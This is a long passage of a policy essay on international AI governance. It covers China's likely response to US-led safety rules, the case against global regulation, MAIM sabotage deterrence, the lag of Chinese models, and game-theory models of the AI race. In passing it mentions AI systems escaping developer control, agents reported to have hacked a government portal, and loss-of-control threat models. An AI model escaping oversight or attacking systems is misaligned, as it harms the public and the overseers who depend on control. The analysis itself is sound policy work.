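Chinese companies might submit to an American test because they want American customers, but the Chinese government has no such reason to accept an American regulator. It also has some means of retaliating. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the United States has to avoid provoking new Chinese limits on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders don't retaliate therefore looks doubtful here. Offering benefits may not work well either. Trump has been open to selling China some advanced chips, but Beijing has avoided them to build up its own industry.

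Supporters of a small start can reply that China has its own reasons to fear AI. A model that escapes its developer's control could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, and Chinese leaders have publicly warned of risks from AI, although they direct some of those warnings at the United States. China could also create its own body rather than obey an American one, and the two governments could compare their tests and recognise each other's results. Plan A works roughly this way, and MIRI's council would give China one of the first two seats. Hassabis's framework gives China no comparable role at the start, so it is the least likely of the three to win over Beijing unless American officials later agree to share control of the standards.

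Lifland also suggests that the United States pause its AI research first to show China that it is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. If the United States had a six-month lead, a three-month pause would use up half of it and give the two governments a little time to talk. That may be worth it to find out what China would do, but Beijing could also draw out the talks while its companies narrowed the gap.

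### Whether a club would harden the rivalry

A club that excludes China could make a later agreement with China harder. Amodei wrote in September that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but in the same essay he called for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. NDTV quotes him as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials are unlikely to adopt safety rules that they see as another way to hold China back.

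The New Indian Express' columnist makes a related criticism using a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two competitors, and its outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the columnist, this ends if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, the United States would gain more by sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing than by tightening its export controls. A model with only two players is weak support for such a broad conclusion, but the advice would take little effort to follow.

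Other countries might also decline to pick a side. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries won't split into blocs to please Washington if Chinese companies offer them cheaper AI models. These countries may also suspect that the safety rules protect American companies from competition. Axios notes a similar fear within the United States, where critics think the largest companies could handle certification much more easily than startups and open-source developers. The result could be an American club and a Chinese one with different tests, each shutting out the other's models.

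A club can reduce this danger by publishing its entry conditions and admitting any country that meets them, as Trager and colleagues' scheme would in principle allow. Its members could also keep the safety rules separate from their efforts to stay ahead in AI. Chinese officials would find it easier to accept a joint ban on AI-assisted bioweapons if it were not packaged with chip controls.

Rivals have made narrow agreements before. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. More than a hundred countries later joined them. France and China refused to join and kept testing above ground for years, but the treaty still prevented much fallout because the countries that had done most of the testing stopped. AI testing rules could partially succeed in the same way, though a ban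 on releasing dangerous models probably could not.

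## The case against global AI rules

Nearly every plan for starting small needs the United States, whose government rejects global rules on AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety (GZERO Media, 2025). That September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026 (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

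Donald Trump went further at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI.

Opponents of global AI rules think such rules would do more harm than good, for several separate reasons. None of them claims that AI is harmless. Trump called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", and Vance said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal (2025).

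### Rules that come too early

Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off", according to Associated Press' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025). In New Delhi, Kratsios gave the example of nuclear power, which he said could have been the basis of an abundant future but was abandoned for decades. The example supports his case well, because countries that turned away from nuclear power often burned more coal and gas, and the pollution killed people whom nobody counted as victims of a safety policy. AI rules could do similar hidden harm. If a model would help chemists find a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year, a rule that delays the drug by a year would lead to 50,000 deaths.

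An international rule may also be harder to correct than a national one. A legislature can repeal its own law, but a government that wants to change a treaty has to persuade the other members or leave. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for favouring "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things without first getting approval and governments deal with harms as they appear.

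That approach works well when a government can reverse the harm. It can order a company to fix a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it can't recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. The harm from delay also depends on the rule. A thirty-day test would delay the drug by about a month, and some 4,000 people would still die as a result, so the test would have to prevent something serious. A duty to report incidents would not delay the drug at all.

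The history of nuclear power also supports the case for rules, because a bad accident can harm an industry more than a safety rule would. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Kratsios himself said that a lack of trust limits how widely Americans use AI, and that governments need policies that protect the public in order to earn that trust.

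### Slow institutions and captured ones

International bodies may be too slow to regulate AI. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote after the Security Council debate that the UN has to deal with technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". A developer may stop selling a model before 193 governments agree on how to test it.

Rivals could also take over the bodies that write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Large companies could do the same, and Kratsios thinks a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents", which can afford to comply more easily than startups.

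Kratsios's most serious objection is about power. He told the Security Council that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations transcript. An organisation that could inspect and shut down any large data centre in the world would be extremely powerful. If an authoritarian government gained control of it, developers would have no other country to move to.

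This is a strong objection to a worldwide inspectorate but a weak one to most other rules, since something like a database of incident reports wouldn't give anyone the power to take over the world. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, also replied that regulation would stay with sovereign jurisdictions, according to NBC News. Slowness is a reason to begin with fewer countries and to let experts update the tests without a new treaty. It may also be a reason to start sooner, because a body that needs three years to reach agreement can't wait until the danger is obvious.

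Rules can protect startups by exempting weaker models, as Hassabis's plan does. Kratsios also said that a focus on safety shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. But Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that the world needed a global framework because a few countries and companies had so much power over AI.

Capture by rivals is harder to prevent, and Americans are not the only ones who fear it. At the same Security Council meeting, Russia's delegate complained that the Council had too many Western members and that a small group of countries would decide what counted as responsible AI. Russia preferred forums open to every state, and China wanted the UN to play the central role. Each government seems to favour the forums where its rivals have least influence, so some of these complaints are probably about who writes the rules rather than whether there should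 be any. If American engineers stay away from a standards meeting, Chinese companies will have more influence over the result.

### Losing ground to countries that cheat

Trump has warned that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). A treaty could restrain the United States more than China even if both signed the same text. An American company that broke the rules would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own employees, while a Chinese company with its government's support could hide a violation more easily.

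How much this matters depends partly on what a lead is worth. An essay in Lawfare argues that the AI race has no end point and that a temporary lead brings only small rewards, because AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did. Caution may also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes the competition as partly a marathon to accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI slightly later but avoids a long power grid failure could benefit more overall.

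These replies are much weaker if AI systems can soon improve themselves without human help. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could catch up, and a government that expected this would be foolish to rely on a promise it couldn't check. But that is a reason to reject only the rules that inspectors can't verify.

### National law and elected leaders

Kratsios says AI governance "must be local" because people in different countries have different needs. He prefers to update existing rules for each use and sector, so that medical regulators handle AI in hospitals and financial regulators handle it in banks. Countries can then learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a bad global rule would affect everyone at once. Voters can also remove a president but not an international official. Trump put this more bluntly in September 2026, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs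 is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026).

Accountability to American voters does not help people elsewhere. OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Australians cannot vote out the American president or write the laws that OpenAI follows in the United States. An agreement on incident reports could at least ensure that their government heard about such an attack quickly.

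National law can be enough only where it exists. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models for security reviews, which Nextgov describes as voluntary. The American counterpart of Britain's AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Relying on the president is also a problem because the office changes hands at least every eight years or so, while published model weights last indefinitely.

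National regulators would still do most of the work under a treaty, so the choice between national and international rules is partly a false one.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

Anyone who rejects global rules still has to explain what would stop a dangerous race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an answer called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower expected a nuclear attack on the other to bring its own destruction.

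Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival's project that seems close to superintelligence, because the rival could use such a system to dominate every other state or lose control of it and endanger them all. States might first secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the project openly with cyberweapons, and finally bomb its data centres or threaten other targets. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that this gradual escalation gives the other side chances to back down. Governments that expect sabotage have less reason to race because they can't expect to win.

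The basic version of deterrence requires neither a treaty nor trust in other governments' promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat of sabotage is realistic because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as one clear reason for sabotage.

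A state can't sabotage an AI project it hasn't detected. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms are harder to watch than chips and data centres, and may matter just as much. American officials said the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them in January 2025. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough could come before they understood what they had seen. They could also suspect a secret project where none exists, for example after finding a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service.

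False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is racing for superintelligence. Spies detect nine in ten such attempts, but they also raise a false alarm in a tenth of the years when no rival is racing. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false, and a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

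Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections put months or years between autonomous research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The first reply is fair, but a policy of sabotage gives governments another way to act on a mistake.

Escalation is at least as serious a problem. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote it as arguing that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a government that sees even a small chance of escaping sabotage may carry on. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, argues that the threat is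 not credible without nuclear weapons.

A determined government could also protect its project from hackers. Its rivals could then stop the project only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection takes time and money away from research, so the threat of hacking slows a project even without stopping it. They also expect that a government's refusal of all talks would reveal its intentions and help others decide what to do next. But knowing that a rival is determined to race would not make bombing its data centres any safer.

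Mueller later proposed a less aggressive form of deterrence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to discourage conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient. This avoids attacks on rivals' data centres but would do less to stop a rival from building AI that the rival couldn't control.

Deterrence would also still involve some agreement between rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage and eventually to verify one another's claims, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce such agreements. These agreements would need far fewer governments than a global treaty does. But MAIM would do little about a terrorist who uses an open-weight model to design a virus, because there would be no large project left to sabotage.

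### Agreements the administration might accept

American officials have kept discussing AI with China while rejecting global regulation. On the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. China's foreign ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation, but it described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA notes that no written statement included this.

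The administration also makes agreements with groups of countries. Four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that it had not yet decided how to proceed, Nextgov reported.

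The administration therefore seems to care less about how many countries join an agreement than about what the agreement would do. It objects to international bodies with authority over the United States and to limits on AI development. A hotline for incidents would involve neither. But if Trump meant his words in Shenzhen literally, he has ruled out even a pause agreed only with Xi, because it would still "control or stifle" AI.

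Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press. Trump could sign it without abandoning his position if each government kept control of its own regulation, but probably not if the compact created an inspectorate or limited how fast companies develop new models.

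## Whether one country outside the rules can undo them

If Trump refused to sign the Manchester compact, the other G20 countries could still go ahead. How much they achieved without the United States would depend on which risk they wanted to reduce, because one missing country can ruin some kinds of cooperation but hardly affect others.

### Barrett's classification

A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country once it exists, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by the kind of cooperation they require.

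Some goods, such as a stable climate, depend on the total effort of all countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so every cut helps and no small country is essential. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, since one country's failure can undo everyone else's work. Somalia had the last naturally occurring case of smallpox, in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease might still exist, according to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and the essay says the campaign would probably not succeed today.

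Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. One country with a capable rocket can save everyone, and it has every reason to pay for the launch itself. Anomaly adds that the country's leaders would still prefer someone else to pay, so countries may supply less of such goods than they should.

Finally, some goods depend on mutual restraint, in which states agree not to do something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Each state may be willing to hold back if it expects its rivals to do the same.

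### Where AI risks fit

Misuse of an open-weight model is also a weakest-link problem, because one country that allows the release can expose all the others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are public, users can remove the model's safeguards and the developer can no longer watch for misuse or ban anyone.

Fewer countries could undo AI rules than could have undone the eradication of smallpox, because smallpox could survive in any country, while only a country with a capable developer can release a new frontier model. But getting those countries to cooperate is harder. Every country gained from eradicating smallpox, since it could then stop vaccinating, whereas a country may win customers by refusing to restrict its AI companies.

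Loss of control is harder to classify because the answer depends on how much damage one system could do. If a single escaped system could permanently take power from humans, safety would depend on the least careful developer. If each escape only shut down a port for a week, the total number of escapes would matter more, and each careful developer would reduce the harm even if another was careless. People often disagree about whether most countries must join because they expect different kinds of accident.

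Preventing accidents caused by racing requires mutual restraint. A company might skip a month of tests because it expects a competitor to release first, although both would prefer to finish testing. An outsider matters for this risk only if it is close enough to worry the leaders, since a developer three years behind gives nobody a good reason to skip tests.

Safety research is closest to a "single best effort" good, which one actor can supply for everyone. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers, it can publish the method and developers everywhere can use it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and motivation to supply a good whether or not others contribute. The United States could plausibly supply much of safety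 research this way.

A company might still do too little safety research, because it pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint international project, with exceptional computing power and access to models, partly because governments and companies may underfund safety by default. Rivals could also share research that gives them little competitive advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety, and suggests starting with risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some methods of verification.

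Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help an outsider catch up. And even if one team discovers a safety method, a careless developer can still ignore it.

### Who the outsider could be

For now, the countries that could do the most damage by staying out are the United States and China. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gap, with the United States hosting about 75 per cent of the computing power it counted and China 15 per cent. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and a country's data centres are an imperfect guide to the computing power its companies can use. *United States vs China* (Heffernan,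 2026) mentions accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips for AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. So a country can matter a great deal without training a frontier model. If Taiwan stayed out of an agreement and sold chips to anyone, a pause would be much harder to maintain.

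The number of developers is less of a problem than it looks, because the Chinese government can bind all of China's companies at once. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier "champions" and a changing group of dozens of strong companies in China. Negotiating with dozens of companies separately would be hopeless. Without the Chinese government's consent, persuading even the best Chinese company to stop would achieve little, since another could take its place.

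### How far behind the outsiders are

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so how far open-weight models lag is a reasonable guide to how far Chinese models lag. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older American model that performs about as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has done this, as have AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

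| Date in 2026 | Evaluator | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

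The estimates vary partly because the methods differ. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the best overall score and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that model. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for the period from 2023 to October 2025. But this method treats close scores as ties, which favours the open-weight model. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

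The gap may be even longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models seem to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that private tests may overstate it if the companies hosting the open-weight models run them badly.

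AISI's result applies only to hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese developers seem to have narrowed it. But AISI warned that they might not repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

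Kimi K3, a later Chinese model from Moonshot, completed the same simulated attack once in ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. A country that wanted to weaken a ban on hacking tools could therefore already release a dangerous model, though not the most dangerous one available.

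*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent. That is a difference in scores, so it doesn't show how many months China needs to catch up.

### Whether the list of outsiders will grow

More countries could become capable outsiders if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a training run that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take a tenth as many in a little over two years. That tenfold drop would take about 17 months at the fast end of the range and nearly four years at the slow end. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the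 computation needed every six months.

One case in Epoch AI's list of models fits these estimates. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 had in March 2023 with less than a sixth of the computation, which means the computation needed halved about every eight months. But the rate depends heavily on which models one compares. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly outscored Grok 4, from July 2025, with about 1 per cent of the estimated computation. That cannot be the normal rate of progress. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have trained that model inefficiently.

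*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that algorithmic progress has a single rate. Earlier work implied that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and surveyed other research, but could at first explain less than a hundredfold improvement. They attribute most of the rest to a change in model design that helps large models much more than small ones. If they are right, a country with a modest data centre gains less from algorithmic progress than usually estimated, and the number of capable countries will grow more slowly.

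Running a model takes far less computation than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A country could therefore host people who misuse such a model even if it could never train one.

### What a delay costs

A rule that delays the members of an agreement lets the best outsider catch up if the delay is as long as the outsider's lag, assuming both sides otherwise progress at the same pace. Epoch AI estimates the lag at four months. At that lag, a 30-day review would leave the outsider three months behind, while a six-month pause would put it two months ahead. A longer lag would hardly matter for the review, but if it exceeded six months, the outsider would still be behind after the pause.

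| Outsider's lag before the rule | After a 30-day review | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months behind | 2 months ahead |
| 6 months | 5 months behind | Level |
| 8 months | 7 months behind | 2 months behind |

Epoch AI's two ways of counting therefore lead to different conclusions about the pause, and CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 leads to a third.

A gradual slowdown would take longer to use up the lead. If a rule made members progress 10 per cent more slowly, they would lose about one month of their lead every ten months, and an outsider four months behind would need 40 months to catch up.

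A pause could still do some good even if the outsider overtook the members. Suppose the members would have built a certain dangerous model in January, and the outsider would build it in May. If a six-month pause held the members back until July, the model would first appear in May, a gain of four months instead of six. In general, the gain is the length of the pause or the outsider's original lag behind the members, whichever is shorter. In this example the members would be behind the outsider for two months, and some of them would probably quit the pause before that happened.

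A permanent ban on releasing the model would gain no more time, because if the members built it in January, the outsider could still publish an equally capable one in May. AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The gap helps only if defenders act quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

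### What the example leaves out

The simple calculation assumes that the outsider keeps up its pace when the members slow down, but much of its progress may depend on them. Chinese companies use American chips, read American research and allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If the members stopped releasing better models, the outsider would have no better ones to distil.

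Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would normally give a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation erases roughly half of that lead. If the outsider's lag did rise to 13 months without distillation, it would still be seven months behind after a six-month pause.

That estimate is uncertain because the same compute advantage gives a shorter lead when everyone is progressing faster. Suppose that more chips and better methods together multiply the effective computation behind the best models by four each year. A country with a sixteenth as much would then be two years behind. If the yearly increase were instead sixteenfold, it would be one year behind.

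Dependence already seems to matter. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months as companies lose access to rented American chips and to distillation. Members of an agreement could try to lengthen the lag with chip controls.

A pause could also shorten the lag. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and some who now work in California might go home if their employers stopped training new models. Investors might move their money too. The calculation can't predict whether the Chinese government would spend much more once it saw a chance to lead, or join the pause.

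### Which rules need whom

Rules on models that are already public need almost every country to take part. If some governments banned removing an open-weight model's safeguards, anyone in a country without the ban could still remove them and share the result online. Very low limits on training also need wide participation. Falcon-40B, which an institute in the United Arab Emirates released in 2023, took about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, according to Epoch AI. It was far from the frontier, but MIRI's draft treaty would have required approval to train it.

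A long pause in frontier training, or a ban on releasing new models with dangerous skills, needs agreement only from the states that can build such models. Today that mainly means the United States and China, plus enough cooperation from chip-producing countries to keep other states from building them too. Neither rule would work for long without both governments. Safety research can start with one country. Testing, security standards and incident reports can also start with fewer countries than a pause or ban, because they make participating developers more careful even if another country stays out.

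These conclusions would be firmer if evaluators measured the lag separately for each dangerous skill, using private tests. A general score is a poor guide to how soon an outsider could help someone make a virus, and AISI's figures cover only hacking. Governments would also need better data on who controls the world's AI chips, including rented ones.

The most useful evidence may be whether Chinese companies fall further behind as they lose access to American chips and to American model outputs they can copy. If their lag grows to nine months or more, much of their speed probably depended on those chips and outputs, and the members could pause for longer than Epoch AI's four months before anyone overtook them. If the lag stays near six months, a long pause without China would not be worth the risk.

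## Whether countries gain by staying out or cheating

China is more likely to join a pause if refusing would leave it worse off. Whether refusing would do so depends on how China's government ranks the possible outcomes and what it expects the United States to do. Game theory studies such choices, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

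People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The main alternative is the stag hunt, or assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, and the hare if not.

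*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that the same race can be either game. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most work that matters to the economy or the military. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to get AGI first, but if either accelerates, both face the extra risk.

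Suppose that, for each of two countries, coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A country that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance of coming first. If both make the same choice, their chances are equal. The table shows each country's expected payoff if the shared risk lowers the payoff by 10, and if it lowers it by 40.

| Choices | Shared risk costs 10 | Shared risk costs 40 |
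|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 40 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

At a cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 70 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival accelerates. At a cost of 40, it is a stag hunt. A country that accelerates then gets 40 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, but 20 instead of 0 if its rival accelerates. The game changes when the shared cost passes 20, because accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 20.

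In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would cheat even if it were sure the other would comply, so a treaty achieves nothing unless it includes penalties, such as the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club. In a stag hunt, a country that trusts the other to comply has no reason to cheat, so the treaty mainly needs to give each side good evidence of what the other is doing.

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can also threaten to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which two countries choose again every round until one of them reaches AGI, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works well if AGI is probably many rounds away and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI might arrive next round, the threat works badly because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. A deal between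 rivals could therefore become harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

### How likely a disaster has to be

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, works out how much risk turns the race into a stag hunt. Let *W* be the value of winning the race safely, *D* the harm from a disaster and *q* the probability that whoever builds superintelligence causes one. If the rival pauses, racing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and pausing is worth zero, so pausing is better when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 per cent if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad, and 50 per cent if the two are equal.

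The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this formula, because nobody loses to a rival that pauses, but it does affect how confident a government must be that its rival will pause. Suppose there is a 20 per cent risk of a disaster that would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 62 per cent. So a government that dreads losing to China may sincerely want a treaty and still refuse to pause first.

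Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They call the situation a "trust dilemma".

By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety can only lose security. This result is almost inevitable because the definition leaves out the harm from a disaster. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. That may fairly describe how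 some officials think, but it is a poor reason to give a disaster no weight.

### How many countries will stay in a treaty

When more than two countries are involved, each can hope that the others will do the work. Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so it can last without a world government to enforce it.

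A simple version has ten identical countries. A country that complies loses 10 points and gives every country, itself included, 3 points. If all ten comply, each receives 30 points and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. If none complies, each gains nothing. If only one country defects, it receives 27 points from the other nine and loses nothing, so it gains 7 more points than it would by complying.

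Now suppose some of the countries form a treaty and choose together what is best for the members. When one member complies, it gives up 10 and the *k* members together gain 3*k*, so they will comply only if 3*k* is at least 10. Three members would gain only 9, so they would not comply. Four would gain 12, so the smallest treaty that works has four members.

Each of the four treaty members receives 12 and pays 10, for a gain of 2. If one leaves, the remaining three stop complying and its gain drops to zero, so it stays. An outsider receives 12 and pays nothing. If it joined, it would receive 15 and pay 10, reducing its gain from 12 to 5, so it stays out. A larger treaty would shrink, because a member of a five-country treaty could leave and still receive 12 while the other four kept complying. The ten countries together gain 80, out of a possible 200.

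If each country's compliance gives every country only 1.1 instead of 3, each member of a nine-country treaty would receive just 9.9 for every 10 it spent. The treaty therefore needs all ten countries. All ten join because the treaty would collapse if any of them left, but each gains only 1.

| Benefit to each country when one complies | Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total if all ten complied |
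|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | No outsiders | 10 | 10 |
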